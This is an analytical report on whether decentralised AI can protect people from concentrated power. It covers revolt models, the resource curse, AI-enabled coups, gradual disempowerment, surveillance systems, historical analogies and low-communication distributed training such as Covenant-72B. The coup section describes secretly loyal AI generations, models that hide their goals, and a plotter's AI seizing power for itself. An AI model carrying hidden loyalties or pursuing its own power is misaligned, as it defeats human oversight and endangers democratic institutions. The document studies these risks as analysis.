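Machines would affect this bargain in two opposite ways. If they took over poor people's jobs and halved their income while average income stayed at 4, revolt would become more tempting, because the poor would have less to lose. Machines that put down revolts would make revolt less tempting. If drones and surveillance cut the share of output that rebels could win from 30 to 15 percent, a revolt would be worth only 0.75 to a poor person who still earned 1, so the rich would not have to offer anything.

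If both happened at once, the poor would again prefer revolt (0.75) to getting nothing (0.5). But even if threats came in only one year in ten, temporary welfare payments could now be worth 0.77, just enough to prevent a revolt, so the poor would get payments but no say in government. With the original numbers, threats this rare would have forced the rich to extend the vote.

The model covers only the threat of revolt, but people can also refuse to work, serve or pay taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed labour, taxes and military service from their citizens. It also cites the political scientist Margaret Levi on how even tax collection depends on most people complying without constant force. Machines that did the work, policing and fighting would weaken all of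 this leverage.

Acemoglu and Robinson explain why elites grant the vote, but the question for today's democracies is whether elites could take it back. They assume that elites cannot, because excluding people is hard once they have the vote and their own parties. Automation could make excluding them easier and give elites more reason to try. In an industrial economy, voters have had little to gain from breaking up factories, which are harder to divide than landed estates, and employers have benefited from public schools. If most people lived on state payments and a few owned the machines, voters would have more to gain from heavy taxes, and owners would get nothing in return.

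Democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries in which states have existed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) therefore treats it as an exception that arose under unusual conditions, which may not last. But two centuries is too short a record to show whether democracy will endure, and culture may have contributed more to its rise than these economic theories account for.

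### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals, without needing productive citizens. Their countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in a similar position. Governments pay for schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would no longer have this reason to pay for them.

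Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If ordinary rich countries came to rely on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

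Some autocrats with oil wealth still provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists quoted by Drago and Laine, attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear from a revolt. Oman's people therefore got welfare without democracy, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts where the rich can buy off a threat.

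Norway escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials since 1905, long before it found oil, and the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that countries without this background can easily copy its success. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that comparing Norway with Congo proves little, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

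This objection is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite a better test by Masi and Ricciuti, who studied how democracy changed in countries that discovered oil. Most became less democratic, except those that were already fairly democratic. This suggests that strong democracies could survive large revenues from AI, as Norway's survived oil revenues. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a harder test, because it does not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state needs. They add that a country that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind countries that did not. Their argument is still a forecast, since the leading AI companies have barely started to make profits and no government relies on taxes from them.

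Decentralised AI could help here only if it spread income as well as models. A government that taxed millions of small owners of productive machines would have to keep them content, much as it does with workers now. If its revenue came from three data-centre companies, it could ignore everyone else, even if every citizen had an open-weight model on a laptop.

### Seizing power with loyal machines

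A ruler or company head might not wait for these incentives to change. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could seize a state, even an established democracy, with AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Such AI would be far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written in April 2025.

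In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain how coups work without AI. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, each unit concludes that the others have accepted the new leaders. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stands aside. Keeping power is harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way because so much of society was unwilling to cooperate.

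AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation if the leader replaced soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only him or her. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law, but Davidson thinks it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's orders. People who run their own AI models would have no say in how the army's machines were programmed, because those machines would belong to someone else.

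Dispersed AI might still help people resist after a coup. If many independent owners controlled the machines that ran hospitals, factories and power grids, they could refuse to serve the new rulers, as striking workers do now. But a regime with a robot army could seize the larger data centres, so this leverage would depend on whether the owners could keep or disable their machines.

A second danger is that the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a next generation that was secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until armies bought and deployed systems that would obey his signal. Researchers have built models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but nobody has shown hidden goals being passed down a whole chain of generations.

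Dispersal offers only partial protection against hidden loyalties. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, but Davidson and colleagues expect such loyalties to be very hard to find, and every copy would have the same one. Models trained separately by independent developers would be safer, and they want armies to buy from several suppliers. But suppose an army bought equal numbers of robots from ten suppliers, and one supplier had corrupted its robots. The army would still be vulnerable if a tenth of its forces could carry out a coup while the rest did nothing, so the other nine-tenths would have to be ready to resist.

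Dispersed AI is most relevant to the third danger, that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to plan a takeover, find legal loopholes, spread propaganda and break into other people's machines, while their opponents had nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher if only one project is at the frontier, but still serious if there are several. One of their remedies is to share the most capable systems with other institutions.

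Even with equal access to models, those with more compute would have more power because they could run more copies. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies, working day and night. A city with a thousandth of that compute could use the same model to check for weaknesses and expose a plot, but it could not match the company's workforce in a long contest.

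There are good reasons to doubt that AI-enabled coups are likely. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, and Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be careful with fully autonomous weapons, although competition could rush them. A plotter's AI might also pursue its own goals and take power itself. These reasons are less reassuring about an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time. Davidson points to Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian without any AI.

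### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control of society without anyone trying to take it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. For example, workers receive about 60 percent of American national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies generally do best by making what people want.

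The change begins with ordinary competition. A company that lets AI make its decisions works faster and more cheaply than one that requires human supervision, so the cautious company loses customers and eventually has to do the same. As wages fall, consumers have less to spend and companies give them less attention. The companies that gain from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes automation harder to slow down. AI companions and AI-written stories gradually replace human ones, so people have less influence over which ideas spread. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little reason to listen to its citizens.

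Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might grow richer while losing their influence over the economy's direction. Or they might become unable to afford land, energy and even necessities, because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

Dispersing AI among many owners would not stop this, and might speed it up. Suppose a thousand independent companies compete to make the same product, and AI does the work for half the cost of employees. Any company that keeps its staff has to charge more or lose money, whereas a monopolist could replace its staff more slowly. The industry would be very decentralised by the measures defined earlier, but its workers would still lose their jobs.

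People could lose all influence over their society even if no single company or state controlled it, and there might be nobody in charge at all. Decentralised AI would help to prevent that loss only if ordinary people also kept some power that did not depend on their work, such as ownership of the machines or a vote that officials had to respect. Competing owners might agree on shared limits, but each would have a reason to break them.

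The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. The account includes many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that slow it down, as if people would watch their own decline without organising against it. He points out that people react to what they expect, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore produce mass movements, new laws or violent disruption long before machines replaced most workers.

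This is a serious gap in the argument, and the history of the vote supports Jedlička, since riots and strikes repeatedly changed its course. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think the economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another and overwhelm it. Neither side can show how strong the resistance would be. Its timing would probably matter greatly, because a general strike is most effective while employers still need workers.

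### Elections that stop mattering

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, later combined the fast and slow routes in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She described three processes that strengthen one another: some people deliberately seek power, most people lose their economic importance, and AI damages everyone's ability to understand what is going on. People find it hard to resist a power grab when they have no leverage, and may not notice one if they are misinformed.

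She does not expect the United States to abolish elections. In her example, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits, and most voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Similarly, people in Acemoglu and Robinson's model receive welfare but have no power when both work and repression are automated.

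Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to prevent it. But she doubts that they would recognise the danger and act together in time. Some remedies would also merely move power from one group to another. For example, government supervision could stop a company from planning a coup but might make it easier for the government to misuse the company's AI.

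Dispersed AI could do more against this combined danger than against economic displacement alone. Hadshar suggests that AI tools might help a large majority organise much faster than it ever has. Journalists and courts could also use independent models to check what governments and companies tell them. But the same tools would help plotters coordinate, and people would need a reason to trust one model over another.

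### The systems governments use now

Governments already use AI to watch and punish people, and the AI does not have to be very advanced. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It traces each one from first planning to current use, drawing on sources such as audits, procurement notices and investigative reports.

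The most centralised systems were China's IJOP, a police platform in Xinjiang, and Russia's Sfera, which the Moscow metro introduced to let passengers pay by face scan. IJOP combines medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, but reportedly uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. By 2022, Moscow police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for protesting. Police still had to make these arrests, so AI reduced the government's need for informers and clerks more than its need for officers.

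The most fragmented system was a network of cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 American cities. A private company, Flock Safety, supplies the cameras, while businesses, neighbourhood associations and private citizens own the data. These owners share data informally with the police, which has given federal agencies a way around state laws. Users have to record why they search the data, but many give reasons too vague to audit. Flock Safety cannot detect this misuse, and no single authority can shut down the whole network.

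Sania and colleagues conclude that centralised and fragmented systems can both support authoritarian practices, because few people can refuse the executive in a centralised system and nobody is clearly responsible in a fragmented one. Their evidence is limited because they looked for features that help authoritarian rule before looking for features that restrain it, and because they had only one clearly fragmented case. That case was only partly decentralised, since many owners depended on one supplier.

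Even so, it shows that having many owners does not protect people from surveillance if those owners willingly share what they collect. The only system that officials had formally dismantled was SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. The city commissioned it, ran it and published results from its pilot. When audits found bias, the city had the information and the authority to shut the system down.

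## Historical analogies and what they show

Nobody has yet seen a society go through the changes these theories predict, so people who argue about dispersing AI often reason from older technologies. This section examines weapons, crops, personal computers, the internet and the Linux operating system. Social scientists have tested claims about weapons and crops on data from many societies. The three computing cases each happened only once, so it is harder to know why they turned out as they did.

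### Cheap and expensive weapons

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought this helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. Tanks, battleships and bombers need heavy industry, so they strengthen whoever already controls it. He counted five states that could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three by 1945.

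Orwell supported the rule with examples and expected exceptions. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied the related question of how technology affected the size of armies. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting only years when a power was at war.

| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
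| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would have starved. France first used railways heavily in war in 1859. Onorato and colleagues compared each of thirteen powers with itself before and after that year, and found that armies grew by about two million men. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, had no measurable effect on army size across these countries. Armies shrank again after 1970, when cruise missiles let governments strike from a distance, but this decline is less certain because great powers have fought few wars since then.

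These results complicate Orwell's rule. Governments needed the most soldiers in the age of railways, tanks and bombers, all of which were expensive. If rulers make concessions to people whose service they need, ordinary people had unusual leverage when some of the weapons Orwell called tyrannical arrived. Mass armies did not guarantee democracy, though, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had them.

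Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, studied how military technology affected democratisation in all independent countries from 1820 to 2010, using the dates when countries adopted 29 technologies useful for repression. The weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, so many autocrats got modern arms while their countries were still poor. Their research summary, *The Perils of Modern Arms*, reports that among autocracies with similar income per person, those with better weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democratic as those with worse weapons. Resistance movements made democracy more likely only where weapons had not advanced faster than the economy. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, tested whether the findings depended on how the study weighted each technology or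 on a few countries or periods, and found them largely robust.

Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule with approval, but they also give a different reason why modern weapons favour rulers. A tank costs far more than a musket, which makes it too expensive for rebels, but modern arms cause more destruction per dollar and per soldier, which makes repression cheaper for a government. This fits the earlier argument about automated armies better than Orwell's account does, because a ruler who needs fewer soldiers has fewer people to satisfy.

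AI is hard to place on Orwell's scale because a frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop, like a fleet of battleships, but anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing. The nearest equivalent to an open-weight model in his essay is the rifle, which peoples without large industries could buy or smuggle. But a smuggled rifle was about as good as a soldier's rifle, whereas a government with more compute can run more copies of the same model. Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and the government's extra copies may be an answer.

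He also wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might instead have plunged the world back into barbarism.

### Grain, cassava and data centres

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that states arose where food was easy to take from farmers. It disputes a common theory that states arose because farming produced a surplus, which fed rulers and soldiers. Farmers harvest cereals such as wheat all at once and have to store them for the year. Stored grain is compact and durable, so a tax collector can find it and carry it away. Cassava, a tropical root, can stay in the ground until a family needs it and rots soon after harvest, so a village could grow plenty of it without having much that a distant ruler could use.

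Mayshar and colleagues first tested this on 1,248 pre-industrial societies. They scored each society's political hierarchy on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that mainly grew cereals scored 0.7 levels higher than the rest, but this could have been because rulers forced people to grow cereals. The researchers therefore used climate data to estimate how many more calories cereals would yield in each place than roots would. They then considered only the differences in crop choice explained by this advantage, which rulers could not change. They found that growing cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, about the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The general productivity of the land had no significant effect once they accounted for cereals.

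The spread of crops such as maize and potatoes between continents after Columbus provided a natural experiment, because it changed what each region could grow. In records for the territories of 159 modern countries, hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots, but not where they merely made the land more productive.

Mayshar and colleagues admit that none of these tests is conclusive. Their evidence on taxation is especially thin, because it covers only 56 societies. But Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They mapped 868 cultures onto a family tree of languages to estimate which features came first. Grain growing probably came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive agriculture was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. They warn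 that their conclusions about cause depend on their model's assumptions and that some samples are small.

A rival explanation is that states formed where people could not easily leave. *The Origins of States*, a blog post, describes how David Schönholzer and Pieter François compared each area's farming potential with that of its surroundings. States were more likely to form where the land was much better than its surroundings, as in the Nile valley, whose farmers could escape a ruler only by moving to much poorer land. In the middle Ganges region, where leaving was easier, trade, public works and organised conflict took about 3,000 years longer to appear than in comparable places that were hard to leave. The post suggests that the link between cereals and states may therefore be spurious. *Pharaoh´s Cage*, a study of ancient Egypt, combines the two ideas in a model in which rulers can impose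 high taxes as long as the land outside their control is much less productive.

Large data centres resemble granaries because they hold thousands of valuable processors in one fixed place, and their electricity supply makes them easy to spot. Household computers are more like cassava, because a government would have to visit many homes to collect the same amount of compute. If a raid costs $10,000 and each processor is worth $2,000 to the government, raiding a site with 50,000 processors would yield $100 million worth of processors, while raiding a home with one would lose $8,000. Seizure is profitable only when the processors at a site are worth more than the raid costs, so dispersal can protect machines even if no single owner could resist.

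Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), by Brukhman, who invests in decentralised AI, goes further. It claims that a rival can outspend a data centre and a government can sanction or seize one, but that neither can do this to millions of laptops, phones and servers. This is too strong, because a government can stop people from using their machines without seizing them. It can order internet providers to block a network or threaten to fine anyone who takes part. It can also make the few companies that supply phone and laptop software disable a program with an update, whereas cassava farmers did not depend on a distant company to keep their fields working.

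A seized data centre is harder to use than seized grain, because the new owner needs engineers, electricity, passwords and replacement parts. A government that takes over a company intact may get all of these, but a mob or an invading army may not. Model weights, by contrast, can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place. Keeping many scattered copies therefore makes a model hard to destroy, but it doesn't stop a government from using the model.

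The theory also helps to explain why people choose technologies that others can control. In the model by Mayshar and colleagues, farmers grow cereals when the extra yield makes up for what tax collectors or bandits take. In its simplest form, if a collector takes a share t of the grain, a farmer prefers cereals when

(1 − t) × cereal yield > root yield.

If the collector takes 30 percent of the cereals, they have to yield at least 1.43 times as much as roots to leave the farmer with as much food. A similar calculation applies to someone choosing between a company's model and a weaker one at home. If the company's model is twice as useful, it is the rational choice unless high prices, surveillance or loss of access would take away more than half of its value. Each customer may choose sensibly and still help to build a stock of compute that one government could seize, a risk to society that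 the price doesn't include.

### From mainframes to personal computers

Advocates of decentralised AI are particularly fond of the personal computer as an analogy. Brukhman writes that IBM believed serious computing needed large central machines, run by institutions that could afford them, until the personal computer disproved this. He thinks the internet and open-source software later defeated incumbents in the same way, and that networks of small computers will do the same to AI data centres. He gives no figures on how power shifted in any of these cases.

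A movement can deliberately make a technology smaller. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak (2026) recalls that many people on the American left in the 1960s hated computers as tools of big business and the military. A group of Californian hobbyists instead tried to build small, cheap machines that would free people from central control. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer industry. Barak, who works on AI safety and wants a decentralised future, sees the same hostility towards AI today and thinks that people who refuse to engage with the technology are giving up their chance to shape it.

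But Barak also points out where the comparison with personal computers fails. They spread because useful machines got smaller and cheaper, while the most capable AI systems have become bigger and moved into ever larger data centres. Bitcoin mining also moved from home computers to warehouses of specialised machines. Barak thinks people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to distribute AI's power, but he worries that concentration may be the default.

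The analogy works better for fixed tasks than for contests. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability has fallen, just as the cost of a given amount of computing did, and Fair Observer notes that Apple's M5 laptops can run and adapt serious models without a cloud service. A person who wants to translate letters or check a contract may soon not need a data centre. A small firm's spreadsheet worked just as well after a bank bought a larger computer, but a town that uses a laptop model to defend its network becomes less safe if its attackers have a better model and more machines. Resisting a government or a powerful company involves many contests of this kind.

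The personal computer also dispersed less power than its wide ownership suggests. IBM lost control of the hardware because many companies could make compatible machines, but most buyers wanted the same programs, which needed Microsoft's operating system. By 2000 an American court had found that Microsoft held a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, although hundreds of millions of people owned the machines. Much computing later moved back into data centres, because a phone or laptop could reach them cheaply over the internet. A movement that put a capable AI model in every home could likewise lose control of the software that connects the machines.

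### Open protocols and large platforms

The internet was built on open protocols, which are public rules for exchanging data. Anyone can write a program that follows the email protocol and exchange messages with everyone else who uses it, without permission from a central company. The web works similarly. But most people came to use both through a few large companies that run search engines, social networks, mailboxes and cloud hosting. Power moved to these services even though the protocols stayed open.

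Email became more centralised even though its protocol stayed open. Spam made mail servers harder to run, because operators have to filter incoming messages and get other servers to accept outgoing ones. Large providers can spread this work over many users. They also decide which messages their customers see, so the freedom to join the network is worth much less to a small server's operator, who can follow every technical rule and still have messages sent to spam.

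A large service may also have little to lose by leaving a shared network. Suppose one messaging company has 80 percent of all users, and people choose their contacts at random. If it stops exchanging messages with other services, its users lose 20 percent of their contacts, while outsiders lose 80 percent of theirs and so have a strong reason to join it. If the company had only 10 percent of users, leaving would cut them off from 90 percent of their contacts, so it would want to keep the network open. A shared network is therefore most likely to stay open when no member is very large.

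Google's messaging services are an example of this change, though Google may have had other reasons for it. Google Talk used an open protocol and, from 2006, exchanged messages with other companies' servers. Hangouts, which Google launched in 2013 to replace it, did not. Email providers still exchange messages with one another, perhaps because even the largest provider's customers need to reach many people who use other providers.

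Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, was partly an attempt to avoid domination by a platform. Its servers exchange posts, and a user who dislikes one can move to another. But newcomers tend to choose large, familiar servers, and separate servers may rent machines from the same hosting company. Users who move can also bring their followers but not their old posts. These restraints are much weaker than a closed platform's, but they give popular servers an advantage regardless of who wrote the software.

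Open rules do not keep a market open by themselves. If AI agents with different owners used a common protocol to trade or negotiate, a company with most of the agents could later withdraw and take its customers with it. Letting owners move their agents' records, permissions and contacts to another supplier could partly remedy this. They would have a freedom similar to that of people whose email address is at their own web domain rather than their provider's, who can change provider without telling anybody.

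### What Linux changed

Linux is probably the best example of open software winning. Linus Torvalds released it in 1991, and thousands of people have since improved it. It now runs most cloud servers, and since 2017 it has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Android phones also use its core. Anyone can copy, change and use it for free, and no owner can withdraw it or raise its price. This made governments and companies that once depended on one supplier's operating system more independent.

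Free software did not disperse ownership of the computers it runs on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out huge numbers of machines that run Linux, and the open operating system gives their customers no more say over the data centres. Linux's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes, but a company that only runs its version on its own servers can keep them private. Free software even helped the cloud companies grow, since they did not have to pay another firm for each machine's operating system.

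Android shows how a company can control the services that run on top of an open system. In 2019 the United States restricted American companies from doing business with Huawei, a Chinese phone maker. Huawei could keep using the open parts of Android, but its new phones could not include Google's app store, maps or other services. Its sales outside China collapsed. Inside China, Google's services were already unavailable and people used local ones, so Huawei's phones remained useful there. The open software protected Huawei only where it also had an alternative to Google's services.

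Open-weight models give their users a similar but weaker protection. A company can keep running a model after its developer withdraws support, as Huawei kept using Android. But most people can only reach AI through apps, cloud services and websites that someone else controls. Nvidia, for example, will control Hugging Face if its purchase goes through.

AI also differs from Linux in how people build it. A Linux programmer can correct one fault on an ordinary computer and send the correction to everyone. A frontier model mostly comes from a single expensive training run, so volunteers cannot produce its successor through small, separate contributions. Companies pay programmers to work on Linux because they make money from the servers and phones that run it. Some companies that publish open-weight models may have similar motives, but they have to spend far more at once.

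Fair Observer recognises this problem, and notes that the Chinese company Alibaba has released three closed models in a row. It proposes a network that pays people who supply computing power or improve the model. The network would need income to make these payments, but users have little reason to pay it for a model that anyone can copy. If the network prevents copying so that it can charge, it gives up much of what made Linux hard to control. It could instead sell a service around a free model, as many Linux companies do, but it would have to compete with cloud companies offering the same model.

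### Four variables that decide who gains control

These cases suggest that four variables affect whether a technology disperses power. One is its minimum efficient size, meaning the smallest scale at which someone can use or produce it at a competitive cost. The others are how easily an outsider can seize it, what people lose by leaving a supplier, and who controls the layer through which most people reach it. For AI, these variables depend on which part of the system a person relies on.

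| Variable | Frontier model used through its developer | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum efficient size | Huge for training and large for operation | Small for operation, but somebody else had to pay for training |
| Ease of seizure | High, because a few sites hold the machines and weights | Low for any one copy, though a ban could deter users |
| Cost of leaving | Low if rivals are equally good and the user can take records along | Low, since the user can keep the old model while trying a new one |
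| Control of the layer above | Usually the developer or a cloud company | Often the makers of the operating system, app store or download site |

The importance of each variable depends on whom people are trying to resist. A company loses power over its customers if they can easily leave, even when its data centres are huge, so three competing suppliers may be enough. They would not be enough against a government that could send police to all three. Against such a government, it matters more how easily the systems can be seized, and a weaker model on thousands of private machines may be worth more than a stronger one in three buildings. That advantage may disappear if the government can also control the software on those machines.

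Minimum efficient size limits what can be done about the other factors. Laws can make it easier to switch suppliers, and programmers can build alternatives to an app store. But if useful AI only works at the scale of a power station, its owners cannot hide it, customers will have few rivals to switch to, and the same few companies will be well placed to control the layers above.

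## Capability: training and running AI on dispersed computers

A model that many people own won't help them resist centralised control if it is too weak to be useful. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of collaborative training projects, describes the main stage of training a language model as affordable only to the largest technology firms. People who want capable AI outside those firms' control can pool their computers to train a model together, or run an open-weight model that someone else has trained.

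### Why training needs constant communication

In training, a computer processes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and calculates a small correction for every weight. Together, these corrections are called the gradient. When many machines share the work, each usually keeps a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. After every batch, the machines average their gradients and apply the same correction, so that their copies stay identical. Each time, they exchange one number for every weight in the model.

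Inside a data centre this is quick. Processors in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). Over the internet it is far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed for consumers. If an exchange may last ten minutes, half for sending and half for receiving, and each number takes 32 bits, the largest possible model has

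60,000,000 × 600 ÷ 2 ÷ 32 ≈ 560 million weights,

which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion. At 60 megabits a second, a single exchange for a model of that size would take about eight days, and its training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

Dispersed machines also fail or drop out during training. In ordinary training, a step can't finish until every machine has finished, so one failure stops all the others. Even in Meta's own data centre, the training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can handle unreliable and mismatched machines, and considers slow connections the more important problem.

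### Sending less, and less often

Local-update training reduces communication by letting each participant work alone for longer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a well-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting anybody.
3. Each one subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference records what it learned.
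4. The participants exchange these differences and average them.
5. Everyone applies the average to the old copy, which gives them all the same new model, and the next round begins.

Douillard and colleagues raised H to 500 with only a small loss of quality, so the participants communicated 500 times less often. But each difference is still as large as the model. SparseLoCo, a later method from Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues' *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2026), compresses the difference before step 4. Each participant sends only the largest changes and rounds each one to one of four values. It keeps a running total of what it has not sent and adds most of that to its next difference, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

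Sarfi and colleagues tested the methods on a model with 512 million weights and eight participants, with H set to 15 for the two local-update methods. Loss is the model's prediction error, so lower is better. Each total is the number of exchanges multiplied by the size of one exchange.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
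| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3% of changes | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of changes | 163 | 5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo came very close to ordinary training when participants sent only 3 percent of the changes, while sending almost 900 times less data. It did worse than DiLoCo when they sent 0.8 percent, so there is a limit to how much participants can compress.

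Quality also falls as more participants join, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. For DiLoCo, Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continues, N participants need about N^0.195 times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. That is about 2.5 times as much for a hundred participants and 6 times for ten thousand. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has trained a large model this way with ten thousand participants. Using six times the compute would be expensive, but a network with enough spare machines could do it.

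### Covenant-72B

The best test of these methods so far is the 72-billion-weight model described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The company Covenant AI trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. The company has since broken with Bittensor. Unlike earlier runs of this kind, which admitted only approved participants, this one was open to anyone with suitable hardware. A validator scored the contributions and chose which to include in each round.

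Participants used SparseLoCo with H set to 30. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits it would otherwise take. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, the chips were busy about 82 percent of the time with a model one-seventh the size.

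The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the download speed that Lidin and colleagues give, which is at most 500 megabits a second. Each participant's update is still about 2 gigabytes after compression, and each of the 20 participants has to download the other 19 updates, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The figures roughly agree if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, but then the participant's connection was much faster than an ordinary household's.

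Few households could have taken part in the run. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At least 70 participants contributed in total, but the organisers capped each round at 20, and an average of 16.9 took part in each round. The participants also exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. By the weakest-layer test, no matter how many strangers joined, the run still relied on a single chip designer and a single storage provider, and either could have become a chokepoint.

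Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and with K2, which the LLM360 project trained in a conventional data centre. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
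| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

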